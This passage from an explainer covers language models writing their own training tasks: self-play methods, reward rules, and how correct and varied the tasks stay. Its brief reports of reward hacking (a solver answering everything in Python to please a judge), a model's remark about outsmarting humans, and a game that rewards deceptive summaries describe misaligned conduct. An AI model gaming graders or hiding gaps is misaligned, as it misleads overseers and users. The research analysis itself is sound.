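| Rewritten by the untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
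| Rewritten by the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reinforcement learning, but rewriting the settings adds up to 11 points. The model in training is also better at choosing settings than the original model. For the second round, the original model put all the tasks on grids up to 6×6. The model in training covered all eight sizes, gave only 5% of the tasks to the 10×10 grid, which it was furthest from mastering, and later moved some of these to 7×7. Chen and colleagues suggest that practice makes the model better at diagnosing its remaining weaknesses. Practice on grid puzzles might also just make it better at reasoning about grids, and their experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

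The information given to the model matters as much as which model is used. When Chen and colleagues gave it the full technical details of its training, such as the reward formula, instead of just the round number and length, its score with three agents fell from 51.7% to 38.8%, which is worse than keeping the random settings. Including the model's explanation of its last choice also hurt performance, because the model then stuck to that explanation when the new failure counts supported a different choice.

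These sensitivities are a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues compared six versions of the model's instructions on the final test and kept the best, so the model's lead over random settings is probably somewhat too large. They used a single random configuration as the baseline, and an unlucky draw would also inflate that lead. With three agents, the trained designer's advantage over the untrained one is too large to be sampling error, but its 2.7-point advantage with five agents could be. They also write that their model beats much larger commercial models as a designer, but the tables list those models beside the untrained Qwen3-4B, apparently as puzzle solvers rather than designers. They didn't test the method against a numerical rule like SCALER's, so it is unclear whether reading about failures is better than counting them.

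### How open-ended the search is

The method that Faro and colleagues call open-ended can reach combinations of settings that nobody thought of, without being told which combinations are hard, but it can't go beyond the settings that people wrote or the levels they chose. Once the model has mastered all the levels, regret will be 0 everywhere and training will stop, just as it does with a mastered pool.

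Chen and colleagues' model has even less freedom to change the training tasks. Its instructions forbid it to add a third agent, although the final test has three to five. The researchers set this limit to see whether skills learned with two agents carry over to more, but a model free to act on its test results might well have asked for a third agent first.

RLVE has no maximum difficulty level, so its sorting tasks can get longer for as long as the model keeps solving them, though they grow only in size. SCALER limits its levels because the task has to fit in the prompt and the solution has to run in reasonable time; in one of its generators, the longest list has 318 numbers. Xu and colleagues point out that a generator's harder tasks still share a few templates and a few ways to fail, so the model can stop learning from them even as the tasks get larger.

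Their solution is to add more generators, and Zeng and colleagues found that training on more of them also improved the model's performance on tasks from generators it had never seen. *TRON* (2026) also uses many generators to train reasoning about images, with 520 that each have a curriculum. But the algorithms do little to choose among so many generators. RLVE draws its generators evenly, and SCALER detects when a generator has stopped being useful but picks the replacement at random. Neither has a way to tell which kind of task the model most needs to learn.

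A larger library is also limited to tasks that generators can express. SCALER accepts only problems with a single correct answer that is a number, a string or a list. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators are a poor fit for subjects that need a lot of knowledge or creativity, or whose answers have no fixed structure. Most of the office work that laboratories are paying people to turn into tasks fits that description.

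Zeng and colleagues tried having the best language models available to them in 2025 write new generators. They found it hard to keep the prompts unambiguous, the tasks valid and varied, and the verifiers reliable without human help. The models had particular trouble inventing tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Sudoku is such a task because a program can fill in a grid, erase some cells and check any answer against the rules without solving the puzzle. Zeng and colleagues went back to writing all 400 generators themselves.

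## Letting the model write its own tasks

The language models that Zeng and colleagues tried in 2025 were poor at writing whole task generators. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues have the model write only one short program and one input at a time, then run the program in Python to get the answer. Other researchers have tried the same split between proposer and solver on long documents, software bugs and simulated apps. When no program can compute the answer, they need another way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

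### A program, an input and an output

Suppose the model, as proposer, writes a program that goes through a list of numbers and keeps a running total, starting from 0. The program adds the next number if the total is even and subtracts it if the total is odd. The proposer also supplies an input, the list 3, 5, 2, 7. Python runs the program, and the total goes from 0 to 3, −2, 0 and then 7, so the output is 7.

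Hiding the program, the input or the output turns this into a task, and Zhao and colleagues name each kind of task after a form of reasoning. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output, 7, and has to find an input that produces it. Several inputs may give 7, so Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any that does. Here the list containing only the number 7 works, so the abduction task is much easier than the deduction task from the same program.

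In an induction task, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes several new inputs and a short message about what the program does. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and Python tests its program on the other half. Suppose the solver sees that the list 4 gives 4 and the list 1, 1 gives 0. A program that alternates between adding and subtracting fits both, but it turns 3, 5, 2, 7 into −7 instead of 7, so it fails if that list is among the hidden pairs. A program that just stores the visible answers also fails on the hidden pairs.

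Every valid task goes into a store, whether or not it earns the proposer a reward. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, it sees a few stored ones and is told to write something different. Before training, the model fills the store with 256 tasks of each kind. Each training step covers 64 proposals and 64 solving tasks of each kind. If too few proposals are valid, the software fills the gap with older tasks. The proposer and solver share the same weights, so each update trains the model to write tasks as well as solve them.

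### From pass rate to reward

For a valid task, the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver predicts the output of the running-total program in three of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.625. If the solver finds a working input for the abduction version in all eight attempts, the proposer earns 0. The proposer earns −1 for a program that crashes or gives different outputs on two runs.

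The effect of a reward on the weights depends on the other rewards in the same step, because the training software compares each proposal with the average for proposals of its kind. Suppose a step had only four deduction proposals. The running-total task earns 0.625, a harder task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, a trivial task earns 0, and a program that crashes earns −1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.72, which gives these scores:

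- harder task: +1.04
- running-total task: +0.69
- trivial task: −0.17
- crashing program: −1.55

The update mainly discourages programs that crash and barely discourages trivial ones. Without the fourth proposal, the average would have been 0.5 and the trivial task would have scored −1.36. The pressure to write harder tasks therefore grows once the proposer learns to write programs that run.

### How much the proposer's training adds

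Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B. The overall score is the average of a coding score from three tests and a mathematics score from six.

| Version | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer earns no reward | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Proposer does not see earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
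| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

The untrained model scored 39.8% overall. A model that practised on tasks from an unrewarded proposer gained 5.6 points, compared with 7 for the full method. The unrewarded proposer still uses the solver's current weights, so it may get better at writing tasks because the model gets better at solving them.

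The remaining 1.4 points could be partly luck. Two of the mathematics tests are AIME papers with 30 questions each. One more correct answer on either raises the overall score by about 0.28 points, so five more would account for the whole difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the proposer may help only moderately because training one set of weights for two roles can make each role harder to learn.

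Showing the proposer its earlier tasks added 3 points, and nearly all the gain was in mathematics, although every training task was about programs. Zhao and colleagues think the examples made new tasks more varied. Using three kinds of task instead of one added 3.5 points. In this experiment, the examples the proposer saw and the kinds of task it could write mattered more than rewarding it for good tasks, and people decided both before training began.

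A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on tasks it wrote itself wrote, while working on a task, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This one remark does not show that the training method made the model more likely to write such things, because Zhao and colleagues did not check for this behaviour in the same model trained on human-made tasks. They call for oversight of self-improving systems and more work on safety.

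### When no program can compute the answer

R-Zero trains one copy of a model to write problems and another to solve them, and it takes the solver's most common answer as correct. The pass rate therefore measures how often the solver's attempts agree. If a word problem makes no sense and eight attempts produce eight different numbers, one of those numbers still counts as correct, so the pass rate is 1/8, whereas an outside verifier would give 0. According to *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero steers the problem-writing copy towards problems with middling pass rates. About half of the attempts agree on such a problem, which may be at the edge of the solver's ability or may just be ambiguous.

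Most requests that people make of a language model have no single answer to vote on. For these, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a contest in which one model plays both sides. As Challenger it writes an instruction, and as Solver it writes several answers, which an existing reward model scores. The Solver is trained to raise its score. The Challenger's reward is minus the Solver's average score on the instruction, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If the answers to one instruction average 2 points and the answers to all instructions in the batch average 5, the Challenger's score for that instruction, relative to the batch average, is +3.

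*Absolute Zero* gives a zero to a task nobody solves, but this rule does not. The Challenger therefore does best with an instruction that no answer can satisfy, and the examples in the paper move in that direction. After 500 iterations, the Challenger generated a question about how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one in its approach to student projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

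In some experiments, the contest eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver began to answer most instructions with Python code, which earned high scores even when it was no help. Kuba and colleagues already penalised the model for drifting from its original weights, which stops the Challenger from producing meaningless strings. They added a quality score, in which the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with two points for a clear instruction and five for an answer that the user would understand and find useful. Both sides receive this score on top of their usual reward, so both gain from a sensible exchange. With this change, they found that they could continue the training more or less indefinitely.

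In a test of the method, GPT-4o compared the answers of the trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with those of the original model. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. It won 40.1% when trained without the quality score, and 40.9% when trained with GRPO on an existing collection of instructions. The original model would win a third of the comparisons with itself, because ties are possible. Self-written instructions did about as well as the existing ones overall. The quality score hardly changed the result in this test, so its main benefit seems to be keeping longer training from going wrong.

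Writing tasks about long documents is harder for people. On the longest texts in LongBench-V2, a test of reading comprehension, people answered 25.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about what they would get by guessing. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on human readers by giving one model three roles. As questioner, the model reads five documents from a larger set and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it receives the whole set and answers the question eight times. As verifier, it compares each answer with the reference.

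The verifier is needed because a correct answer may use different words from the reference. It judges each of the eight answers to a question eight times, and the majority decides. An answer also counts as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word. In training, the verifier is rewarded for each judgment that matches the majority. A verifier that accepted every answer would always match its own majority, so Yang and colleagues train it on cases where the majority verdict matches the word-for-word check.

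The questioner loses half a point for a question that the model can answer without the documents, since such a question tests memory instead of reading. It also receives up to three of its recent solvable questions, with their documents, and instructions to write something harder. The questioner therefore has more to read as training continues, and its questions can draw on more documents at once.

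Yang and colleagues compared SPELL with ordinary training on a fixed set of questions that DeepSeek-R1 had written about the same documents. SPELL led to larger and more reliable gains. This is some evidence that questions should change as the model does, but the two runs also differed in who wrote the questions, and only SPELL trained the model to write questions and verify answers. People still chose the documents and the question formats, which were general questions, financial calculations and multiple choice.

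### Tasks that the proposer has already done

In *Absolute Zero*, a deduction task is guaranteed to have an answer because Python computes it before the solver sees the task. Self-Play SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta and several universities published in 2025, uses a similar guarantee for software bugs. The model introduces a bug into a working code repository, and in its other role it has to repair the code. A repair must exist because the original code worked. Tests define the bug, so no one has to write a description of it. Bugs that a model plants on purpose may differ from the ones programmers create by accident.

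Liu and colleagues extended the guarantee to tasks that take many steps in a simulated setting. They trained models in ALFWorld, a household that the model explores through text, ScienceWorld, a similar text simulation for school science, and AppWorld, a collection of apps that the model operates by writing code. AppWorld's tasks took five months of human effort to produce. A model that reads only a description of such a setting can't easily write these tasks itself, because it doesn't know what is possible there and might, for example, ask for an apple in a kitchen that has none.

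The proposer in Explorer-Zero therefore explores first and then carries out its own task. Suppose it finds an apple in the fridge and declares the task of putting a hot apple on the table. It takes the apple out, heats it and puts it on the table. After each of the first two steps, it records a checkpoint, a snapshot of what has changed in the kitchen, and it takes a last snapshot when the task is finished. The software then resets the kitchen and gives the solver only the description of the task. The solver succeeds if the kitchen ends up matching the last snapshot, though it may use a different apple.

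If all eight of the solver's attempts fail, an ordinary verifier gives eight zeros and GRPO learns nothing. Explorer-Zero instead gives a failed attempt the share of checkpoints it reached. If three attempts take the apple out of the fridge but never heat it, each earns 0.5 and the other five earn 0. The average is about 0.19 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the three attempts score +1.29 and the others −0.77. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the rewards, so these scores match those for the Countdown puzzle with three correct answers in eight, and partial progress changes the weights as much as real success would.

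Partial credit also makes uniform groups much rarer. Suppose a failed attempt reaches no checkpoint 60% of the time, one checkpoint 30% of the time and both 10% of the time. The chance that eight failures all earn the same reward is then 0.6⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 1.7%, compared with 100% without partial credit. By the end of training, about 22% of attempts in AppWorld earned nothing, compared with 39% in a version without checkpoints.

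The rule can give full reward to an unfinished attempt. An attempt that takes the apple out and heats it, but leaves it on the counter, reaches both checkpoints and earns a reward of 1. The proposer can prevent this by also recording the finished state as a checkpoint.

The proposer's reward starts from 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's pass rate on the whole task. This term is highest when p is 0.5. The reward for SPELL's questioner also peaks at 0.5, but it follows a narrow bell curve. The table compares these rules with the one in *Absolute Zero*.

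| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | Explorer-Zero, before bonuses | SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* gives its highest possible reward to a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, while SPELL gives the same task almost no reward. No experiment has compared these reward rules within a single method, so the choice seems to rest on each team's view of which tasks the solver learns the most from.

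Explorer-Zero gives the proposer a bonus for each checkpoint and each different type of action it uses. Explorer-Zero adds these bonuses instead of multiplying by them, so a valid task that the solver never completes still earns some reward. The proposer might collect bonuses by adding pointless steps, so Liu and colleagues traced which of its actions in AppWorld contributed to the final result. The share of useful actions was higher with the checkpoint bonus than without it. During training, the average number of checkpoints per task rose from about 0.8 to 2.3.

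They also compared Explorer-Zero with Self-Challenging Agents and their adaptation of R-Zero. The R-Zero adaptation treated the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. In Self-Challenging Agents, a model that never trains explores the environment and writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and examples of failure. The table shows the share of test tasks completed by a 4-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld and a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld.

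| Training | ScienceWorld (%) | AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Explorer-Zero, proposer writes tasks without exploring | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero, no checkpoints | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero, full method | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-made tasks | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 63.3 | 69.2 |

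In ScienceWorld, practising on tasks that the proposer wrote without exploring left the model slightly worse than no practice. That version and the adapted R-Zero both relied on the solver's most common result, but their scores were 20 points apart in ScienceWorld and 18 points apart in AppWorld. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal here, so small differences between methods in this table deserve little weight.

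Self-Challenging Agents does not train its proposer, yet it beat R-Zero in both settings. Together with the ablation in *Absolute Zero*, this suggests that reliable checks matter more than training the proposer. Explorer-Zero trains its proposer and beat both methods, but Liu and colleagues did not test a version with an untrained proposer, so the advantage may come entirely from exploration and checkpoints.

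Human-made tasks still produced better results than any of the self-written ones. Training on both kinds worked best, with 200 steps of self-play followed by 150 steps on human-made tasks. Some of that improvement may come from more training.

Liu and colleagues also describe a more ambitious method, SPADE (2026), in which the model writes whole simulated environments. The reward for an environment is the gap between the solver's performance with a hint and without one. An environment gets no reward if its task is impossible, since the hint doesn't help, or trivial, since the solver doesn't need it. The gap serves as an estimate of regret. The older PAIRED method uses a second, stronger agent to estimate regret, but SPADE uses the hint instead, so it needs only one solver.

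### Earlier answers as new starting points

A model can also create new tasks without inventing new problems. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) build each new task from an existing task's instruction and one of the model's earlier answers, and the model has to improve that answer. They call the method ExIt, short for Exploratory Iteration.

Suppose the original task comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the model's earlier program scored 0.6 out of a possible 1. A revision that scores 0.7 makes a quarter of the possible improvement, so it earns 0.25. A revision that scores less than 0.6 earns 0. The improved program can then become the starting point of another task. This method needs no separate proposer, and the verifier for the original task also works for the new one.

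ExIt trains the model on one revision at a time, but each answer can seed another task, so chains of revisions can become as long as the training allows. If the model were trained on whole chains instead, the researchers would have to choose a maximum length in advance, and each task would take several times as much computing.

The software has to choose among a rapidly growing number of starting points. Jiang and colleagues rank them by the variance of the scores in each group of rollouts, which extends learnability, p(1 − p), to tasks with graded scores. The software keeps only the highest-ranked starting points. A new starting point has the same rank as the one it came from until the model has tried it. If the model always succeeds from a starting point, the variance there is 0, so any new starting points that come from it initially have the lowest possible rank. The ranking takes almost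 no extra computation because it uses rollouts that training needs anyway.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which would leave ExIt with many near-identical starting points. The software therefore sometimes prompts the model for a valid answer that takes a substantially different approach. One version also gives more weight to rollouts whose answers differ from the others in the group.

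Jiang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned nothing from the Kaggle task Random Acts of Pizza when trained on it alone, but did learn when also trained on two other Kaggle tasks. This is a single case, and people had made all three tasks. ExIt's tasks also all derive from human-made ones, such as the 1,280 competition problems in its mathematics experiment. The method gives the model more ways to practise on those problems, and practice at revising its work, but it can't introduce a new kind of problem.

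### Task, scaffold and solution together

All the proposer–solver experiments above used models with at most 32 billion weights. Ornith has applied the idea to a model with 397 billion, the largest in its Ornith-1.5 family, though the model uses only some of those weights for each token. The earlier Ornith-1.0 learned to write its own scaffold as well as its solutions. A scaffold is the software around the model that organises its work, for instance by running its code and returning any error messages so that it can try again. Ornith-1.5 also writes the tasks. It proposes a task, builds a scaffold for it and attempts it, and reinforcement learning improves all three steps together.

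Ornith's reward for a task is the product of its validity, difficulty and novelty scores, according to DataNorth's *Ornith releases Ornith-1.5*. A task that scores 0.9 for validity, 0.8 for novelty and 1 for difficulty would get a reward of 0.72. A near copy of an earlier task might have the same validity and difficulty but score only 0.1 for novelty, so its reward would be 0.09. If Ornith added the scores instead, the totals would be 2.7 and 2.0, and the copy would get about three-quarters of the first task's reward. Multiplying means that a task has to do reasonably well on every measure, but also that a mistake in one measure, such as the validity check wrongly rejecting a good task, can wipe out the reward.

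When the model writes the scaffold, task difficulty is harder to measure, because the pass rate depends on the scaffold as well as the task. A poor scaffold could make an easy task look suitably hard. A better one would raise the pass rate on the same task, which would lead the proposer to write harder tasks. If this works well, the model gets better at organising its work and faces harder problems as a result.

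Ornith's model card shows Ornith-1.5 well ahead of Ornith-1.0 on most tests but reports no ablation, so the improvement might come mostly from the self-written tasks, the scaffolds, or further training.

Some companies use AI to help develop models, but it is unclear whether the AI chooses the training tasks. Recursive, a start-up that hopes to build AI that improves itself, released a coding model for laptops called Flint in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that the company's own AI helped to build it. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built the model in less than four months, and that the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part of the work, including data and training recipes.

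A system like this does the work of the engineers who design the training, while the proposer in *Absolute Zero* writes tasks within a procedure that engineers designed. Help with data might mean writing reinforcement learning tasks or, equally, filtering Flint's pretraining text. Flint is therefore better evidence that AI can help develop a model than that a model can choose its own training tasks.

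## Keeping self-written tasks correct and varied

A proposer's reward depends mostly on the solver's pass rate, but a task with an ideal pass rate can still be useless for training if it is broken or nearly identical to many others. A task is valid if it has a right answer and its verifier accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A set of tasks is varied if solving them takes different skills. Differences in skill are much harder to measure than differences in wording.

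### Why broken tasks look hard

Suppose a model writes 100 word problems with answer keys, and ten of the keys are wrong. The solver attempts each problem eight times. Of the 90 problems with correct keys, it solves 80 in seven of the eight attempts and the ten hard ones in two of the eight. On the ten problems with wrong keys, it usually gives the true answer, which is graded wrong, but in one of the eight attempts it repeats the mistake that produced the key and is graded correct.

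If the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, as in *Absolute Zero*, it gets 0.125 for each easy problem, 0.75 for each hard one and 0.875 for each broken one. Broken problems are a tenth of what the model wrote, but they make up all of the ten problems with the highest rewards and half of the top 20. An algorithm that picks the tasks with the lowest pass rates would then train the solver to repeat the proposer's mistakes. Training the proposer on these rewards would make wrong answer keys more common.

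A reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half does better in this example because it puts the ten hard problems first. This works only because the slip is rare; if the solver made it half the time, the broken problem would get the highest reward. Shared slips are most likely when the same model writes the key and solves the problem, since it has the same misconceptions in both roles.

So the pass rate can't vouch for the answer, and something else has to.

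### Running code, writing tests and proving

*Absolute Zero* runs Python code to get the answers to its tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose code partly because it is checkable and can describe any computation. Running the code no longer guarantees a correct answer key when the task is to write a program that fits a description, because someone then has to write tests.

Tests cover only the cases their author thought of. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prime-number checker whose only test is that it returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" only for 3 passes. The paper calls a verifier sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. This test is complete, since any real prime checker would pass it, but not sound.

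One remedy, used in Self-Challenging Agents, is to have the model check its verifier by writing a solution that should pass and several that should fail. If the "only 3" program were among those that should fail, the single test would be rejected for accepting it, and the model might add a test for 5. A program that returns "true" for every odd number would still pass. The method catches only the wrong solutions that the model thinks of, and a solver trained to pass the tests may find others.

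Wilf and colleagues use formal proof instead. Their proposer writes specifications for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification might require the list to be non-empty and state that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The solver writes the program and any proof steps Verus needs, and Verus accepts the program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input.

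Verus is sound but not complete, so it rejects some correct programs, typically because the proof lacks a step. Under GRPO, a correct program that Verus rejected would score below the group average and become less likely. Wilf and colleagues therefore train the solver only to imitate programs that Verus accepted, without penalizing the ones it rejected.

A proof keeps the solver from getting credit for a program that violates the specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. If the proposer specifies a function that finds the largest number in a list but omits the requirement that the result be in the list, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can represent will pass with a valid proof. Wilf and colleagues check that each specification is well formed, and on average only 47.7% were. No software checks that a specification describes a function anyone would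 want.

Their ablations compare correctness, variety and difficulty within one method, which is rare. The model is Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and the score averages its success with one, five and ten tries on three sets of verified programming problems.

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3 |
| Proposer does not see how hard its example problems were | 40.9 |
| Proposer sees the same example problems every time | 38.7 |
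| Solver trains on its solutions without checking them | 27.9 |

Removing the check lowers performance by 15 points, removing the changing examples by about 5, and removing the difficulty labels by about 2. Without the check, the solver imitates all its own attempts, right or wrong, so the 15-point drop shows that the method needs some kind of check. It doesn't show that proof works better than ordinary tests, because no ablation used ordinary tests.

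### When the model votes on the answer

*R-Zero* treats the Solver's most common answer to a problem as the correct one. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. The software keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree, which removes problems so unclear that hardly any two answers match. Without this filter, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 49.1% to 47.4% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% on general reasoning.

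But to keep tasks suitably hard, the filter also discards every problem on which eight or more answers agree. Those are the problems where a vote is most likely to give a correct answer key.

R-Zero measured how accurate its answer keys remained by asking stronger models for the true answers. It used GPT-4o on 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, and Google's Gemini in a separate check. It also tested a version in which one set of weights serves as both Challenger and Solver. A round is 15 training steps, and the model scored 42.6% on mathematics before training.

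| Round | Keys right, by GPT-4o (%) | Keys right, by Gemini (%) | Mathematics score (%) | Keys right, one model in both roles (%) | Mathematics score, one model in both roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

Judged by either GPT-4o or Gemini, the share of wrong answer keys rose over the rounds. Their estimates differ considerably and neither is a perfect judge, so it is hard to say whether a third or a half of the keys were wrong by the third round. The cause seems to be that the method is designed to make the problems harder. By GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's problems right and 47% of the third round's. When the Solver is right less often, its most common answer, which serves as the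 key, is also right less often.

The model kept improving for three rounds even though its answer keys were this bad, probably because training towards the most common answer made it more consistent. A more consistent model scores higher on every test problem where its most common answer was already right. This gain would run out once the model answered consistently, whether or not the keys got worse.

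R-Zero suggests that wrong answer keys are probably not the main reason for the eventual decline in performance, which did not begin at any particular level of key accuracy. The 0.6-billion-weight model peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving in the third round with 48.8% right. The paper suggests that training only on self-made data may also narrow what the model produces.

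The version with one model in both roles had worse answer keys in every round and began to decline after the first. The developers attributed this to overconfidence when the same model sets and solves a problem, which is the kind of shared mistake in the word-problem example.

### Taking answers from documents

A model can also look up the answers to the questions it writes. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a Challenger a passage from one of 20,000 web documents. The Challenger writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The Reasoner, which has the same weights, must then answer without seeing the passage. The correct answer therefore comes from outside the model, and the Challenger can ask about things the Reasoner doesn't know. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a related idea to search agents, using a proposer that writes questions with verifiable answers.

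As the questions get harder, the source passage supports the answer key less firmly. Liu, Jin and colleagues show two questions that the Challenger wrote from the same passage about the scale of the solar system. The first, from early in training, was about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives as 3,475 km. The second, from much later, described an alien moon of that size, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The task was to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or 149.7 million km. The nearest option is 149.6 million km, which is the passage's figure for the distance from Earth to the Sun.

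This is a good question with a correct key. The number comes from the passage, but the claim that it answers this question comes from the Challenger's own reasoning. The reward would not have exposed a mistake in that reasoning, because a SPICE question counts as valid if it has the right format and software can read it. The Challenger is instructed to test its own question, but that test relies on the same reasoning.

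Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8% on eleven tests before training, 40.7% after training without documents and 43.9% after training with them. Documents therefore added a useful amount, though most of the gain came without them. The exact margins over rival methods are somewhat suspect. For OctoThinker-8B, another of the models, SPICE's score equals the best rival's to the decimal on seven of the eleven tests, and two of those seven have more than 10,000 questions. Separate training runs would very rarely match like that.

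Liu, Jin and colleagues also compared proposer rewards in SPICE, keeping the rest of the method the same. The rule from *Absolute Zero* gave an average of 40.7%, R-Zero's rule 43.6%, and a bell curve centred on a pass rate of one half 44.9%. They conclude that a model learns most from tasks it solves about half the time. Wrong answer keys may also explain part of the difference. *Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward to a task solved once in eight attempts. This is safe when Python computes the key, but when the key may be wrong, broken tasks are concentrated at such low pass rates.

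Explorer-Zero takes its answers from a simulated world after the proposer has changed it. To prevent invented details, Liu, Belli and colleagues also discard any task that names an object or app that never appeared while the proposer was carrying out the task.

### Writing, summaries and other work without a right answer

None of these sources can supply a correct answer for a task like writing a short story. The usual substitute is a judging model, such as the one that Chu and colleagues train alongside the proposer and solver in J-Zero. A judge costs money to run and can't reward qualities it doesn't detect. The solver can also exploit the judge's preferences, as when Kuba and colleagues' Solver started answering everything in Python.

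In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？*, an article on whether models can improve themselves outside mathematics and code. Its evidence comes from one paper, *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which turns a writing task into a game in which the software already has the answer to one question.

The game resembles a party game about finding a spy. Five players, all copies of the model, each summarise the same government report. Four see the whole report, while the fifth, the spy, sees it with one continuous fifth of the text masked out. Each player then reads all the summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote. The software picked the spy, so it can score every vote exactly, and it trains the voters with a reward of 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one.

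The votes then determine the writers' rewards. Suppose three players vote for the spy and two for one of the honest writers. With the method's two constants set to 1, the spy earns −2.5, the honest writer under suspicion −0.875, and the other three +1.125 each, which adds up to 0. The training software then subtracts each role's average reward, because the spy has the harder job. In a test on mathematics and general reasoning, training with this correction raised the model's average score from 41.4% to 50.4%, while training without it lowered the score to 37.5%.

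Only the voters' rewards are strictly self-verifiable, though Wang and colleagues use the term for the writers' rewards too. The writers' rewards depend on opinions about whose summary looks worst, and Wang and colleagues label them non-verifiable in their pseudocode. The method works only if worse writing draws more suspicion. Wang and colleagues tested this in 100 games each of summarising and story-writing, and found that players who drew more votes had also written worse pieces, as ranked by GPT-4o.

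The results on writing are strong. Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They put the game-trained Qwen3-4B above the untrained one 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. Wang and colleagues also trained a model using GPT-4o to grade against written criteria, which cost about $900. The game-trained model won 48.9% and 48.2% of its comparisons with that one, so it roughly tied at no grading cost. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, which probably favoured the model trained on its grades.

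The spy and the honest writers share weights, and a spy does well by hiding that it has not read part of the report. Wang and colleagues want writing that is "both higher-quality and more deceptive". Such deception is harmless in a story, but in a summary it might teach the model to fill gaps with plausible inventions. Their summary scores measure overlap with a reference text and GPT-4o's preference, and neither is a direct check for invented facts.

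The game also supplies a check but not the tasks. The reports and story prompts come from existing collections, and the players write their own problems only in the mathematics version. The 机器之心 article reports that practice at summarising helped story-writing and the reverse, but it omits that the model trained on mathematics did worse at creative writing than the untrained one, winning only 40.9% of comparisons.

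### How a proposer starts repeating itself

Correct tasks can still be near-copies of each other. Suppose the proposer writes a problem about two trains that the solver gets right half the time. If the reward peaks at that pass rate, the problem gets the maximum reward, and GRPO makes the proposer more likely to write similar problems. The same problem with different speeds gets the same reward, so the next batch contains more train problems. In theory this corrects itself, because the solver learns to solve train problems, the pass rate rises and the reward falls. By then, however, the proposer has become less likely to write anything else, and the solver has trained on one kind of problem.

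Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated text gradually lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. R-Zero's developers name this as a possible cause of the decline in their own models. The decline came later in larger models, with the versions that have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights doing best after the first, second and third rounds, respectively.

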